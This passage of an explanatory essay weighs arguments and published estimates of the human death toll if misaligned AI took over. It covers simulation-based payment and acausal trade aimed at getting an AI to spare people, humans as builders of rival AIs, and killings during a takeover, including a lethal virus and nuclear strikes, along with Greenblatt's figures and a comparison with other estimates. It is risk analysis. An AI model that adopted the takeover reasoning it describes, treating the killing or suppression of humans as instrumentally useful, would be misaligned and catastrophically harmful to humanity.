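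$$10p > 1-p, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{1}{11}$$

A chance of just over 9 per cent is therefore enough. The AI may become sure that its world is real as it spreads through space, but by then it will have rewritten itself.

One planet is too small a reward, because sparing people would also delay the AI's expansion. Matolcsi puts the loss from a year's delay at no more than a hundred-millionth ($10^{-8}$) of everything in reach, even if aliens are expanding towards us and would take some of it first. If $C$ is the AI's loss and $B$ is the reward, the condition becomes $pB > (1-p)C$. If $p$ is 10 per cent, the reward has to be more than nine times the loss, or $9 \times 10^{-8}$ of the simulators' resources. Matolcsi expects people could easily raise some fraction of a ten-millionth ($10^{-7}$), so the reward might be just enough to make up for a full year's delay.

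He would reduce the reward for each person the AI killed during its takeover. He would still give it two planets if it left only some people alive and free, or if it destroyed everyone's body but kept them as conscious uploads. He published the plan partly so that a future AI would read it and have evidence that some humans would carry it out.

### Whether the AI would fall for it

Soares argued in an earlier essay that decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things. He thought an AI could tell when it had reached the real world, which has vastly more computing power than any simulation people could run. People would also find it hard to fake a real stock market's response to a superintelligence's trades. Matolcsi accepts this for humans with today's technology, but argues that a civilisation with the resources of whole galaxies could do far better, and could also tamper with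 the AI's sensors or even its thoughts. The AI would also fail the test if it stopped to investigate before making its promise.

A harder problem is that an AI in a simulation would have to guess what the simulators wanted. Soares asks why they would reward kindness to humans rather than, say, filling the universe with corkscrews. Matolcsi answers that the beings with the best reason to simulate Earth at this point in its history would be the descendants of people like us. But a hostile AI that had conquered its own universe could also want to simulate this period. A commenter suggested that it could run simulations of its own youth that took little compute, so that young AIs would expect to do best by pursuing their goals without regard for humans. Matolcsi replied that it would also have to offer young AIs more than the humans did. Some people would give up many planets to save one Earth,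 while an AI that valued all planets equally would lose by giving up more than one.

Another commenter, Wei Dai, doubted that people alive now could bind their descendants to any such plan. People who had come safely through the arrival of superintelligence might no longer want to give up ten planets for one. Matolcsi compared his pledge to a child's promise to spend a hundred-millionth of any future fortune on action figures, which he thinks most rich adults would honour. That may be true, since they would hardly notice the money, but Dai pointed out that people who valued every planet as much as the last would notice losing even a tiny share.

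The plan offers rewards and avoids punishments for both practical and moral reasons. An AI that gave in to threats would encourage others to threaten it, so a clever AI might ignore threats. Matolcsi therefore promises a computer to run on even to an AI that fails.

### Trade between parties who never meet

Acausal trade is a bargain between parties who can't communicate or affect each other. Each does what the other wants because it predicts that the other will reciprocate. In many versions, the parties live in different branches of reality. Under the "many worlds" interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a chance event happens in some branch. Humans in a branch where AI went well might make paperclips on behalf of an AI in a branch where it went badly, if they predicted that the AI would spare the humans in its own branch in return.

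Matolcsi regards his plan as a form of acausal trade. An AI that adds up paperclips across all branches would care about the total payment, not the number of simulations. He would run many anyway, because an AI that ignored acausal trade might still worry that it was in a simulation.

Soares's essay mainly replies to the hope that an AI with a good decision theory would repay the people who built it. Some decision theories do tell an agent to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma if its opponent will cooperate only when it does. But Soares points out that such an agent would not cooperate with a rock that has the word "cooperate" written on it, since the rock does the same thing whatever the agent decides. People who build a dangerous AI by mistake are like the rock, because they can't understand its mind well enough to release it only if it would repay them. The AI therefore gains nothing by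 repaying them. If they understood it that well, he argues, they could use the same skill to build a friendly AI.

This is a strong argument against expecting gratitude. It does not rule out payment by humans elsewhere, who could make their payment depend on what the AI did. How much they could pay depends on how many of them there are. Suppose a share $q$ of comparable worlds turn out well, and each gives a fraction $x$ of its resources. Spread evenly, the payment for each of the other worlds is

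$$\frac{qx}{1-q}$$

If $q$ is 10 per cent and $x$ is a ten-millionth, the payment is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸, barely enough for a year's delay at Matolcsi's highest figure. If only one world in a billion turns out well, the payment is 10⁻¹⁶, too little for even a minute's delay at that figure.

Soares suspects that survivors are extremely rare among the branches that split from ours recently. A person can be unsure whether humanity will succeed even if the outcome is the same in nearly every branch, just as they can be unsure of the answer to a sum. If success would have taken 75 lucky coin tosses, only one branch in $2^{75}$, or about 4 × 10²², would survive. Even if those survivors gave away everything they had, they could hardly buy one star for each of the other branches.

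Greenblatt and Matolcsi reply that small accidents, such as whether a researcher falls ill, change how much safety work gets done. If such accidents make almost no difference to the outcome, they argue, then Soares's work on safety can't make much difference either. Soares answers that the work is worth doing as long as nobody knows what the outcome will be. He agrees that 75 coin tosses could change a great deal over 50 years, because different people would be born. But he argues that survivors in branches that split off so long ago would have many other doomed worlds to think about, and less reason to choose ours.

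After Matolcsi offered him a bet, Soares withdrew one of his objections, that simulators could not tell real doomed civilisations from merely possible ones. He now accepts that they could watch for real species about to build a dangerous AI and run the test on those. He thinks this amounts to an indirect way of selling humans to nearby aliens, and he expects the result to be weird rather than nice.

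Habryka points out that trade can only spread good fortune from worlds that did well to worlds that did badly, so it helps little if nearly all worlds fail. He also isn't sure he would make such a trade, since a successful civilisation might find it easier to recreate Earth in its own universe.

Outsiders could therefore pay an AI to spare humanity, but only if the AI took these unseen payers seriously before it had killed everyone, and valued what they offered in places it might never see. Matolcsi admits that the AI might refuse to give up a real planet for a hypothetical reward.

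### Humans as a source of rivals

Even an AI with no use for people's land could have reasons to kill them. Soares points out that humans who have built one superintelligence could build another, with different goals and enough power to threaten the first. He thinks killing people would probably be easier for the AI than protecting everything it built from such a rival.

This motive seems weak once a takeover is complete. People would need advanced chips and a lot of electricity to build a rival, and the AI could deny them both without killing anyone. One commenter added that a superintelligence should worry more about its own successors, since it would be far better than humans at building them. The motive is much stronger while the AI still has rivals or can't watch everyone. Habryka thinks this risk accounts for much of what an AI would lose by sparing people, since each year it holds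 back on Earth gives a hostile AI another year to appear.

### Deaths during a takeover

An AI might also kill people to win a conflict with them. An AI far stronger than humanity might not need to, but one only slightly ahead would have to worry that people would launch missiles, sabotage its machines or build a competitor. One commenter on Greenblatt's notes considers this by far the most likely route to extinction. They think that if an AI had enough robots to keep its industry running, releasing a lethal virus would make the rest of its plan much more predictable.

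Slight caring would not prevent this. If killing billions of people raised the AI's chance of success by one percentage point, sparing them would mean giving up 1 per cent of everything it hoped to gain, far more than an AI that cared only slightly would accept. Matolcsi accepts that, for the same reason, his ten planets would not stop an AI from using nuclear weapons on a country that stood in its way.

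Greenblatt is somewhat reassured that human coups usually kill only a small part of the population. The comparison is doubtful, because coup leaders generally want subjects to rule and other countries to trade with, and an AI might need neither. He argues more convincingly that an AI that gained power gradually could lose if it killed people early, because survivors would fight back. In *AI 2027*, the AI already controls nearly everything by the time it kills people, so killing them barely helps it win. Killing 90 per cent of people might also add little to an AI's chances if killing 30 per cent had already broken their resistance. Greenblatt guesses that even a large nuclear war would kill under a quarter of humanity.

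The more AIs tried to take over, the more likely it would be that at least one of them stood to gain from mass death. Failed attempts could also kill people.

### Preferences that people could not survive

An AI might care about humans in a way that was bad for them. Training data contains a great deal about people, so an AI could learn preferences about what people should be like or what should happen to them. A participant in the 2023 exchange between Christiano and Soares asked why an AI that devoted a trillionth of its resources to kindness would not devote another trillionth to watching its enemies suffer. Christiano answered that spite evolved in humans because it was useful to them, while an AI would gain little from it in training. The questioner thought spite might still arise if developers trained AIs against one another or tried to teach them a sense of justice.

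Greenblatt also considers outsiders who might pay an AI to harm people, perhaps to carry out a threat against someone who cares about those people. The result could be worse than extinction, but he thinks all such motives are unlikely, partly because an AI that reflected on its values would probably end up caring about something less specific than what happens to the humans now alive.

### How Greenblatt's estimate works

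*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* combines these possibilities into one of the few published estimates with the reasoning included. All its figures are for the case where misaligned AIs have already taken over.

Greenblatt begins with industrial expansion, which he thinks would kill everyone if the AIs had no reason to prevent it. He puts the chance that they have at least a slight reason, from either caring or payment, at about 85 per cent. He then allows a 20 per cent chance that a slight reason is not enough, for instance because the AI is impatient or caught in a race:

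$$0.85 \times 0.80 = 0.68$$

So there is a roughly 70 per cent chance that people have this protection and it works. He also sees a 30 per cent chance that AIs would spend over a thousandth of their resources on keeping people alive. That cuts the 20 per cent to about 15, and he makes another small allowance for AIs that don't want to expand quickly. This leaves a 25 per cent chance that expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone.

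Hostile or harmful preferences add a 4 per cent chance of extinction. The takeover itself adds 5 per cent, and kills about a quarter of people on average if expansion doesn't kill everyone. The three chances of extinction come to 24 per cent, which Greenblatt rounds to 25. In the other 75 per cent of cases he expects about 35 per cent of people to die:

$$0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.35 \approx 0.51$$

On average, therefore, about half of all people die. This average covers some futures in which everyone dies and others in which hardly anyone does, so half of humanity is not necessarily the most likely death toll.

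Doubling each input while keeping the rest the same makes its effect clearer. The table treats the causes as independent, which gives a slightly lower chance of extinction than adding their probabilities. It also assumes that expansion kills everyone exactly when AIs have no reason to spare people, which fits Greenblatt's 15 per cent. Harmful preferences are assumed to kill 7 per cent of people on average.

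| Change | Chance of extinction | Average share who die |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 50% |
| No reason to spare people: 30% instead of 15% | 36% | 59% |
| A slight reason is not enough: 30% instead of 15% | 22% | 55% |
| Harmful preferences twice as deadly | 26% | 54% |
| Takeover itself twice as deadly | 27% | 67% |

The chance of extinction depends most on whether AIs have any reason to spare people, and the death toll depends most on how violent the takeover is.

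The 85 per cent is also the input that critics dispute most. In a later comment Greenblatt gave separate figures for its two parts. The 35 per cent chance that AIs care enough was one. The other was a 75 per cent chance that trade would give them enough reason, provided that they care about acausal trade and nobody pays more for a different outcome. If the two were independent and those conditions held, the chance of at least one would be

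$$1 - 0.65 \times 0.25 \approx 0.84$$

This is almost exactly his original figure, but most of it comes from trade, the most speculative part of the subject. If trade never worked, only the 35 per cent would remain, and the chance of extinction in the table would rise from 22 to 68 per cent. Arnold's upper limits, 25 per cent for caring and 10 per cent for trade, would put it at about 70 per cent. Greenblatt agrees that caring and trade are linked, since learning that humans would not bother to rescue strangers would make both less likely.

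In the same comment, he raised his estimate of the chance that expansion kills more than half of humanity from 25 to about 35 per cent, but left his estimate for extinction at about 25 per cent. He called the original notes low-effort, and one reader said they never knew how seriously to take such percentages.

### Other estimates and what they assume

People in the field often give a "p(doom)", which Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains as a best guess at the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. That can include futures in which people survive but no longer hold power, so many published figures don't measure the chance of human survival. The article adds that there is no scientific way to determine the odds.

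Christiano believes that an AI takeover has about a 50 per cent chance of killing billions of people. In 2023 he put the chance of a takeover at 22 per cent, and the chance that most humans die because of one at 11 per cent. He gave a further 9 per cent chance that most humans die because of AI in other ways, such as more destructive wars.

Soares and Yudkowsky are far more pessimistic. Matolcsi says they tell people that AI will kill their children with a probability above 90 per cent. Their book's prediction is conditional on somebody building a superintelligence with methods like today's. Barnett, at the low end, told Dillon that he sees about a 5 per cent chance that misaligned AI directly causes extinction, if AI at least as important as the Industrial Revolution arrives this century.

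Several estimates in the news in 2026 did not assume a takeover. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within ten years at over 10 per cent. It also gave estimates of 10 to 20 per cent from Hinton and up to 20 per cent from Musk.

| Who | Estimate | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
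| Greenblatt | 25% for extinction | A misaligned AI takeover |
| Christiano | 50% for billions of deaths | An AI takeover |
| Soares and Yudkowsky | Over 90% for AI killing people's children | Superintelligence built with methods like today's |
| Barnett | 5% for extinction by misaligned AI | Transformative AI this century |
| Hubinger | Over 10% for extinction within ten years | No takeover assumed |
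| Hinton | 10–20% for extinction by AI | No takeover assumed |

Greenblatt's 25 per cent and Barnett's 5 per cent may be compatible, because Greenblatt's figure assumes a takeover and Barnett's does not. If a takeover had a 20 per cent chance of happening, close to Christiano's figure, and a quarter of takeovers killed everyone, the overall chance of extinction from takeover would be 5 per cent. At Greenblatt's rate, Hubinger's figure would require a more than 40 per cent chance of an AI takeover within ten years. Hubinger must therefore think that a takeover is that likely, that it would be deadlier than Greenblatt expects, or that AI could wipe people out without taking over.
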